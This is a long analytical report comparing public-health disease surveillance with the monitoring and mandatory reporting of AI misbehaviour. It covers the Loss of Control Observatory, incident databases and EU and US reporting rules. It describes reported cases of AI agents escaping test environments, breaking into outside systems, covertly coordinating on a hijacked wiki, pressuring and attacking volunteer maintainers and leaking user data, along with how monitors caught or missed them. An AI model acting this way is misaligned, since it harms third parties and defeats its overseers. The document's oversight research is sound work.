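2. Filtering. GPHIN's software scores each article for relevance. It passes on the high scorers, discards the low scorers and leaves the rest to analysts. ProMED's editors read what comes in and choose.
3. Verification. A ProMED specialist, such as a virologist or a vet, judges whether a report is plausible and adds a comment. WHO staff ask the country's health ministry whether the story is true.
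4. Alert. ProMED emails its subscribers, sometimes before anyone has confirmed the report. In that case it labels the message a request for information, so that readers who know more can reply.

On February 10, 2003, ProMED published a question from a doctor who had heard, third-hand from an online chat room, that hospitals in the Chinese city of Guangzhou had closed and people were dying. The next day, China told the WHO of about 300 cases of the disease later named SARS. GPHIN had picked up Chinese news of a respiratory outbreak in late November, more than two months earlier, but no international alert followed, so the delay came after the news had been collected.

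*Hot spots in a wired world* (Heymann and Rodier, 2001) counted 578 outbreaks that the WHO had verified in about three years. GPHIN was the first source for 56% of them. That is a strong record, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because an outbreak that no journalist or doctor wrote about would not be among the 578.

### When attention looks like illness

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches instead of their reports. Its designers compared 50 million common search terms with CDC figures for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. They kept the 45 terms that together tracked those figures best. In a season held back for testing, the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the CDC figures and came out one to two weeks sooner.

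Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and Google revised the model that September. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, the revised model's estimate was about twice the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Google's engineers blamed the news, since alarming stories about a bad flu season lead healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage could explain an error that lasted two years. They suspected Google's changes to its search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses. Under either explanation, searches per sick person had risen, and the model was built to read more searches as more illness, so its estimates rose too.

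In 2013 Google retrained the model to make it less sensitive to search surges driven by news. In 2014 it added recent CDC data, and in 2015 it stopped publishing estimates. Lazer and colleagues had already shown why the CDC data would help. A simple forecast from CDC reports that were several weeks old had an average error about a third smaller than Google's, and combining the two cut Google's error by about half. The search data was useful as long as someone kept checking it against patient counts.

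### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory is the largest attempt at event-based surveillance of AI misbehaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Common Dreams, the Observatory's researchers want governments to track AI misbehaviour much as they track disease outbreaks. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's first five months, from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. The Observatory searches X for users' transcripts in four stages.

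| Stage | What happens | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Software collects posts that mention AI, use a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Screening | A cheap, fast model removes irrelevant posts and keeps borderline ones | 183,420 |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads the text and images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9; a post needs at least 5 | 895 |
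| Deduplication | Software merges posts about the same event, and people check 14 viral incidents by hand | 698 |

A score of 5 requires clear evidence, normally a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert. A scheming-related explanation must also be more plausible than mundane ones. Because either misalignment or covertness is enough, an agent that openly ignores an order to stop can count. The Observatory therefore calls its cases "scheming-related", and its total of 698 is not a count of scheming cases. Only one incident scored 8 and none scored 9. Since 516 scored exactly 5, raising the threshold to 6 would cut the total to 182.

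To test the judge, two experts scored 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement using a version of kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between their consensus and Opus 4.6, the best of nine models. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the judge, because a consensus of two people is steadier than either person's own score. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best model and to report its result.

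The greater difficulty, as with Sheahan's test set, is that real cases are far rarer among the 183,420 posts the judge had to score than among the 52 it was tested on. If it wrongly gave a 5 to only one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 credible reports would be false, and 52 posts are far too few to rule out that error rate. Reading a random sample of the 895 and tracing each one to its author would directly estimate the positive predictive value.

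### Why the count rose

The Observatory identified 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives later figures. The daily averages below are calculated from the counts, and the last two periods overlap.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
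| November 13 to February 8 | 314 | 3.6 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

By August 9, the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents in total.

The case for a real increase up to March rests on two comparisons. Posts that passed the screening stage rose only 1.7-fold between the first month and the last, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If people had just begun to complain more about AI, all three numbers should have risen by about the same factor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the increase in daily incidents was far too large to be chance, but they acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could have caused it.

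Four things multiply together to produce the count:

Incidents counted = amount of use × misbehaviour per use × share of cases that somebody posts × share of posted cases that the judge accepts

Growth in use is the hardest of these to rule out. Several popular agents and agent models came out during the five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own accounts and files. The comparison with related posts doesn't correct for this, because those posts also include complaints about ordinary chatbots. A screenshot of an agent deleting a file is much more convincing than one of a chatbot giving bad advice about it. If people moved from chatbots to agents, the share of posts with strong evidence would rise even if neither product had become worse.

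The comparison accounts better for changes in willingness to post, though it adjusts only for more people complaining, not for people supplying better evidence. If users learned to attach the agent's full log, more posts would pass the threshold without any change in how agents behaved.

Viral attention is the weakest rival explanation for the rise up to March. Deduplication removes most repeated posts about one event. A famous story could still prompt other people to post their own incidents, but it should also prompt many vague or doubtful posts, and the number of posts that passed screening rose much less than the number of incidents.

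A rough calculation shows how much any estimate of misbehaviour per use depends on the unknown factors. If use of agents doubled and the share of cases that people posted with convincing evidence rose by half, those two changes alone would triple the number of such posts. To explain a 4.9-fold rise, misbehaviour per use would then have to be 1.6 times as high as before (4.9 / 3). If use had tripled instead, misbehaviour per use would have risen by less than 10%.

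The later figures are a further reason for caution. In June the daily average was about half what it had been in early March. Use of agents is unlikely to have halved in three months, so something else must have lowered the count, such as better models, less interest in posting, or a change in how the Observatory collected posts. An effect of similar size could have raised the count before March.

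The count nearly doubled again in July, during a summer of prominent news stories about AI. That month, agents in a security test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*). *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026) mentions about 700 OpenAI systems that communicated through an improvised message board. News like this could make users quicker to recognise strange behaviour and post about it, as news of flu led healthy people to search for it on Google.

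Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that a growing share of incidents fell into the higher severity classes. This share is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the total number of incidents, because a general increase in posting should bring in mild and severe cases alike. But the share could also grow if people who have just read about a dramatic case are more inclined to post dramatic ones.

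The Observatory could make a stronger comparison by using data it already collects to compare scheming-related incidents with ordinary agent errors, such as misreading an instruction. Its scoring scale includes these errors, and the same people post them, about the same products and with the same kind of screenshot. If scheming-related incidents rose much faster than ordinary errors, growth in use and changes in posting habits would be poor explanations. Flu vaccine studies use a similar design, comparing patients who test positive for flu with patients who have the same symptoms but test negative.

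The evidence so far supports a rise in reports, and probably in incidents, between October and March. It is too weak to show that any given session became more likely to go wrong.

### Counting from the news

Other AI incident databases rely mostly on journalists. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, had numbered 1,697 incidents by September 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 between May and July, fewer than half as many as the Observatory recorded in July alone. The two totals measure different things, because the database includes any alleged harm or near-harm involving AI. Incident 1,697, for example, is a police officer's reported use of a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

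The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. One entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, is a news story about the Observatory's July figures. The monitor classed this story about 300 earlier incidents as a new incident, with an AI-written explanation that it described harm that had already occurred. ProMED's specialists would probably have caught this error during verification.

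A database can also draw press attention in turn. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, report that the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale.

Abraham and colleagues propose using incident counts in the way health agencies used incomplete case counts during COVID-19, to judge which phase a problem has reached. They define six phases:

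1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
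6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work.

Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for early signs to conducting audits and requiring reports. But the phases depend on rates, and news databases contain only counts.

### A test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars in California allow a check on the method, because companies that test them there must report every collision and the total distance driven. Abraham and colleagues classified each month from January 2019 to February 2025 twice, once from the AI Incident Database and once from the state's collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the method achieved:

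κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is almost no agreement. Delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months made little difference.

The result is partly due to how few incidents reach the news. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. In 54% of months the database had none, so the method assigned those months to "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that the state's figures never produced. Agreement therefore could not have exceeded 46%. The two sources also use different case definitions, since a minor scrape must be reported to the state but rarely makes the news. The test is good evidence against using sparse news counts to judge the phase of a problem, but weaker evidence about harms that the press covers every week.

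Adjusting incident counts for distance driven can reveal a possible improvement in safety that the counts alone would not show. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of news-reported incidents stayed almost flat, while the number per million miles drifted down. The downward trend was weak enough to be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the statistics. They read the incident reports and picked out three turning points: the first incident involving the self-driving company Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and the accident in 2023 after which Cruise withdrew. Two of these matched important changes in the state's data, but the researchers had also analysed that data, so the test was not blind. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who had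 not seen the collision record.

Deepfakes have no official count to check against. To measure exposure, the researchers used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they adjusted for public interest using Google searches. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months, even when they changed the model's settings. This shows that the calculation is stable, but not that a program's popularity among programmers tracks how many people make deepfakes with it.

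### Asking a question with a denominator

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start from the exposure instead of adding it at the end. Their SORT format specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, as in "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] occur per [period]?" For coding agents, a question could be "Among sessions in which the user has forbidden deleting files, in how many per month does the agent delete one?"

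An analyst then estimates two trends, one in exposure and one in harm per exposure, and reads off one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted protection |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue what works |

If the evidence can't support even a rough estimate, the answer is "unclassifiable". The Observatory's figures would be unclassifiable because nobody outside the companies knows how many agent sessions took place.

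For their main example, Mengesha and colleagues consider US conversations in which people seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025. Incident databases were almost useless for measuring the trend. A search of the AI Incident Database counted two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, but nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of cases instead of describing a single one.

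The researchers therefore built an estimate from other sources. They estimated that about 34 million people in the US used chatbots weekly in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that share to all chatbots. They also used OpenAI's tests to estimate that the model gave an undesired reply 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20%, then 8% from October.

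| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so the trajectory is "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. Even with a mitigating trajectory, these estimates imply that about 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

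The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI measured undesired replies on deliberately challenging conversations and the estimate applies those rates to every conversation on the subject. The downward trend depends entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so the fall in harm per exposure from 60% to 33% is the fall in that share. If other companies' chatbots did not improve as much, the fall was smaller. The framework makes this dependence visible, whereas a count of news stories alone would have hidden it.

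### What reports catch and what logs catch

Even companies with full access to their own systems depend on people to tell them about failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), cited by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services. Infrastructure was the main cause, so the figure is weak evidence of how often monitors miss misaligned behaviour. Still, monitoring left many incidents for people to report even though most of the faults were technical, and a service failure is usually easier to define than deception.

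Reports are especially useful when the harm falls on someone outside the session. The Observatory's highest-scoring incident began when an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. He was not the agent's user, and the incident became known because he wrote about it. Eastern Eye describes another case, in which an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. A judge that checked only whether the agent had completed its task might have recorded a successful booking.

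People can also report on products whose logs the developer never receives, such as downloadable models, and they can describe a fault that no judge has instructions to look for. They also know what they wanted, which may not be clear from a transcript.

Logs record cases that nobody notices and cases that people aren't free to discuss. Eastern Eye notes that most of the Observatory's cases this year came from software developers, and many people who use agents at work can't publish what happened. The Observatory found no clear examples of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning differs from how it reached its answer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to spot. A log also contains the whole session, including any instruction that a user cropped out of a screenshot. A company can count all the sessions in its logs, which it needs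 to do to calculate a rate.

A developer can get more from both by connecting them. If a user who reports a problem also supplies the session's identifier, staff can check the claim against the log and see whether the monitor had flagged it. They can then estimate how many cases both sources missed, with a method that epidemiologists borrowed from counting wild animals:

Estimated total = (cases found by the monitor × cases reported by users) / cases found by both

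Suppose the monitor finds 400 confirmed cases in a month, users report 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitor has caught 40% of the users' cases. If it catches the same share of all cases, the total is about 1,000, of which 570 are on neither list. The real total is probably higher, because users, like OpenAI's employees, tend to report the conspicuous cases that a monitor also catches most easily. Cases that neither users nor the monitor could recognise can't appear on either list, so the estimate leaves out well-hidden scheming.

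## Who must report, who sees the data and who acts

A developer that finds a fault by comparing its logs with users' reports can still keep the finding to itself. In public health, whoever holds the data rarely has that choice, because laws and agreements specify in advance who must report a disease, who may see the report and who must respond. AI companies have only recently become subject to similar rules, and a series of incidents in 2026 tested those rules.

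### From the clinic to the national agency

In England, a doctor who suspects a notifiable disease, such as measles, has three days to tell local health officials, and should phone within 24 hours if the case is urgent. The doctor does not need a test result to report. A laboratory that identifies a listed pathogen has seven days to report it.

In the United States, each state decides which diseases must be reported and how quickly. Reports usually name the patient because officials may need to trace other people at risk. Federal privacy law lets doctors send these reports without the patient's consent. States then send case records to the CDC without names. No general federal law requires states to share these records, so the national count depends on their continued cooperation.

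Health departments also share syndromic data by agreement. Each state or local department that contributes to the national platform has a data-use agreement with the CDC and decides which other agencies can see its detailed records. This makes departments more willing to share, but someone following an outbreak across a state border may need permission from departments in both states.

These arrangements work partly because the person who reports is seldom to blame. A doctor who reports measles didn't cause it, loses little by reporting and can face penalties for staying silent. A health department that receives a report can act on it directly, for example by isolating a patient or closing a restaurant.

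### Warnings between countries

A government that tells other governments about an outbreak has much more to lose. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, set out what it must do:

1. Assess. Within 48 hours of learning of an urgent event, national officials ask four questions. Is the event serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Could it spread across borders? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?
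2. Notify. If the answer to at least two is yes, the government has 24 hours after the assessment to tell the WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox, require notification whatever the answers.
3. Verify. If the WHO hears of an event from another source, such as the news, it can ask the government about it. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
4. Respond. The WHO's director-general takes advice from a committee of experts, decides whether the event is an international emergency and recommends measures. Governments don't have to follow them.

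WHO members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The 24-hour deadline stays the same, and the WHO still cannot fine a country or inspect it without its consent. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

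Verification matters most for the comparison with AI. A rumour is enough to start the deadline for a government to answer, so the government can't avoid its duty to answer by failing to notify.

### When reporting is punished

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on November 24, 2021. According to the National Academies, other countries benefited from the report. US laboratories began testing for the variant, and hospitals took steps to keep intensive-care beds free, before Omicron became dominant in the US at the end of December. The first confirmed US case came a week after South Africa's report.

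Within days of the report, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa. The US restrictions covered eight countries and lasted until the end of December, although the variant was by then spreading widely in the United States. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. The regulations require governments to justify such restrictions to the WHO, but the WHO can't overturn them.

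Indonesia withheld information for a different reason. Early in 2007 it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, after learning that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister argued that poor countries were supplying viruses for vaccines they could not afford. Other countries could no longer track how the virus was changing in a country where it was killing people. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework under which companies that use the shared samples contribute money and set aside some of their products for countries in need.

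Both cases come down to a comparison of losses. Let R be what a government or company loses by reporting, P what it loses if somebody exposes its silence, and q the chance of exposure. Self-interest favours reporting only when:

q × P > R

Suppose a company would lose €5 million in business by reporting an incident, and €15 million in business and fines if it stayed silent and others exposed the incident later. Staying silent has the lower expected loss when the chance of exposure is below one in three. Travel bans increase a country's loss from reporting an outbreak. The influenza framework reduced the loss from reporting by giving countries something in return for their samples. Audits or outside researchers make exposure more likely.

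### Privacy and money in sewage testing

Health departments don't ask residents for consent to test a city's pooled sewage, and residents could hardly refuse without leaving the sewer system.

Pooling protects privacy less as the group gets smaller. The National Academies cite early research in which waste from six of eight aircraft tested positive for the COVID-19 virus when each flight had one known case. Testing the sewage of a single school or care home could also lead officials to individuals.

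Others may also want to use the data. Sewage contains traces of illegal drugs, and police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have used them to help find a drug maker. Towns may refuse to take part if residents expect the police to see the results, and health officials would then lose their warning of outbreaks. A programme can reduce this risk by barring police use, setting a minimum size for the groups whose results it publishes and asking local representatives for approval in place of individual consent. AI monitoring needs the same protection for small groups, because a count of flagged sessions from a firm with 12 employees reveals far more about each person than a count from a million users.

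Funding is the other weakness, as the US wastewater network's reliance on unspent pandemic relief has shown. If a network stops sampling, the gap in its baseline makes unusual results harder to recognise when sampling resumes.

### AI reporting rules in December 2026

Five sets of rules matter most for the companies that build the largest models.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
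|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk": serious incidents and possible remedies | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it: the same incidents | EU AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No duty to publish |
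| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
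| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report from the office |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Companies may comply by following the Code of Practice or by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

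The Code has a counterpart to event-based surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report. After its first report, a company must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

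Article 73 sets strong rules, but it has little to apply to until the provisions on high-risk systems start. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lets a provider send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. The article covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and its starting date was August 2, 2026. But an amending law published on EUR-Lex, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the provisions that define and regulate those systems. They now start in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

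The same law changed who receives some of these reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms. The office will receive the incident reports for those systems and pass them to a national authority.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the Code specifies a method of analysis. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one's monitor catches most cases and the other's catches hardly any.

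The definitions exclude more incidents than the deadlines do. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU counts an incident as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California goes further in one respect by counting cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even before anyone is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's definition. If an agent loses its user's files, or lies about its work without creating any larger danger, the incident falls outside the state laws and usually outside the EU's too.

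### Five incidents in the summer of 2026

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reviews three incidents from that summer. In July, Hugging Face detected the break-in mentioned earlier, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its models were responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its own tests had taken actions against real people and projects without permission.

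Two more came to light in September. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. In the other, an agent got out of its isolated test environment at OpenAI on September 20, according to press reports that Parekh (2026) summarises in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*.

| Incident | Who noticed | When the public learned | What outsiders could check |
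|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | July 16; OpenAI's part on July 21 | Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions |
| Claude in three organisations' systems | Anthropic, on rereading old test records | Late July, about three months after the earliest case | Anthropic's account |
| UK test | The institute, from unusual network traffic | August 4 | The institute's detailed report |
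| German wiki | Outside researchers | Early September, about four months after the events | The agents' posts, about 18,000 in all |
| Escape on September 20 | OpenAI's monitor, within 15 minutes | September 26 | OpenAI's account |

Outsiders could check the most when the agents had left traces on computers outside the company. Hugging Face had its own logs and could publish a timeline without asking OpenAI. The wiki's posts were on the open internet. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside a company's systems, nobody outside the company has a record of it.

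Anthropic's search shows why voluntary effort still matters. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. Even a perfect judge would have had to read about 70,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of finding one, by the sampling formula given earlier. No outsider could have done that without Anthropic's records. IST notes that all the incidents it studied involved just two companies and asks whether this is a coincidence. The reason may be the companies' models, or it may be that these companies looked hardest and published what they found.

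The September escape is the best result for automated monitoring, but it also shows that the response to a flag can be slow. The monitor flagged the agent after 15 minutes, and training continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A faster detector would have saved at most 15 minutes.

Accounts of even the fullest disclosure differ. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the UK institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, while IST's account of the same report gives 17. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code, but he refused. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it happened. It had also deliberately turned off some safeguards and given the agents some faulty instructions.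 Readers need such details to judge how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the test, and IST calls for companies to publish the instructions they gave.

Independent reviewers may not fill the gap. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. METR said its review would be brief, would answer a fixed set of questions and would not fully investigate the cause.

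Parekh cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of which had not been made public and some of which came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. In late September OpenAI disclosed dozens of cases in which agents had sent internal data to outside websites. The data included 53 images supplied by ChatGPT users, whom OpenAI said it could not notify.

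### The wiki and the missing deadline

The German wiki incident is the clearest test of the European rules. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet for weeks before that. Two days after the confirmation, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was investigating.

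The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". They would have the same problem with a health department that announced an outbreak but withheld when it learned of it.

OpenAI also may not have had to report at all. Nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. Constantin (2026) makes the same point about the Code in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Article 55 may not apply either, because its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research model. Another model, GPT-5.6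 Sol, also took part, so this argument may not cover the whole incident. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether this argument applies to the wiki.

A rule that starts at release leaves a serious gap because it doesn't cover internal use, when a new kind of misbehaviour is most likely to first appear.

PYMNTS reports that OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised its own framework. A company framework could specify what to publish when no harm has occurred, which the law leaves open. But the company would still decide which incidents met its test, and it could change the test later.

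### One company in four roles

In the wiki case, OpenAI owned the records, ran the monitoring, operated the agents and decided when to speak publicly. Public health usually divides these roles. A hospital holds the records, a laboratory tests the sample, a health department investigates, and a restaurant or water company may be the source.

The division isn't perfect, because a hospital that reports infections patients caught on its wards is reporting on itself. A government that reports an outbreak under the International Health Regulations is in a position close to an AI developer's, since it owns the data, runs the surveillance and may suffer for what it discloses. But a government also has sick citizens to protect, whereas the people harmed by an AI agent may have no connection with its developer. Hugging Face and the owner of the German wiki, for example, were not using OpenAI's agents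 when the agents reached them.

Public health limits these conflicts by making sure the conflicted party is not the only source of information. The WHO can act on news reports and demand an answer. Doctors and laboratories report separately, so a case that one fails to report can still appear in the other's records. Auditors can reread a hospital's charts to find infections it didn't count. AI regulation has very few such checks. The Commission now has wide powers to request information, but it has to know there is something to ask about.

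A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can also discourage it from looking. Suppose two companies have the same number of faults, but one rereads all its test records and reports the six cases it finds, while the other keeps few records and finds nothing. A regulator that judged companies by their number of reports would favour the second. The regulator can correct this by requiring a minimum standard of monitoring and checking it with planted cases. A company with few reports would then have to show that its monitor would have found more cases if they existed.

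### Near misses, protected reporting and an independent body

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. On the evidence so far, the wiki takeover and the volunteer's refusal of harmful code were both near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely used system for doing so.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues studied 11 existing reporting systems in medicine, transport and digital security. Their paper, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, proposes requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting users, businesses and others volunteer reports of milder ones. They want the compulsory list to start narrow, because a broad one would bring in so many trivial reports that serious events would be hard to spot. They accept that voluntary systems miss a great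 deal even when they protect the people who report.

Aviation offers a model for that protection. Pilots and others in the United States can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs with the aviation regulator. NASA is a good recipient partly because it can't punish pilots. It removes identifying details before publishing reports. A person who reports an unintentional violation can avoid a licence suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. In the earlier formula, this reduces R for honest mistakes and keeps P high for serious wrongdoing.

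European guidance already takes a small step in this direction. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That is weaker than protection from penalties, and a company's lawyers may still advise waiting until the company is sure it has to report.

An independent body for AI could combine these features with the WHO's power to verify. No such body exists, and the following design is an inference from the health and aviation systems above.

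- Any person could send it a credible report of AI misbehaviour, and the developer would have 24 hours to give a first answer.
- Companies could report near misses in confidence, and the body would have no power to fine them for what they disclosed.
- Severe events would still go to a regulator that can impose penalties, and the duty would cover models in internal use.
- The body would publish a short entry for each confirmed incident: when it began, who noticed it and when, when the company reported it, and what the consequences were.

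With those dates, outsiders could calculate how long detection and disclosure took. If the rules had been in force in 2026, a researcher's message about the wiki would have triggered a deadline, even without proof of harm.

An AI body could publish the consequences of an incident at once and withhold the method until developers had fixed the weakness. Companies would object that incident reports reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that attackers could use, but this concern applies much more to technical details than to dates and consequences. Software security has long treated the two kinds of information separately. After the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such problems.

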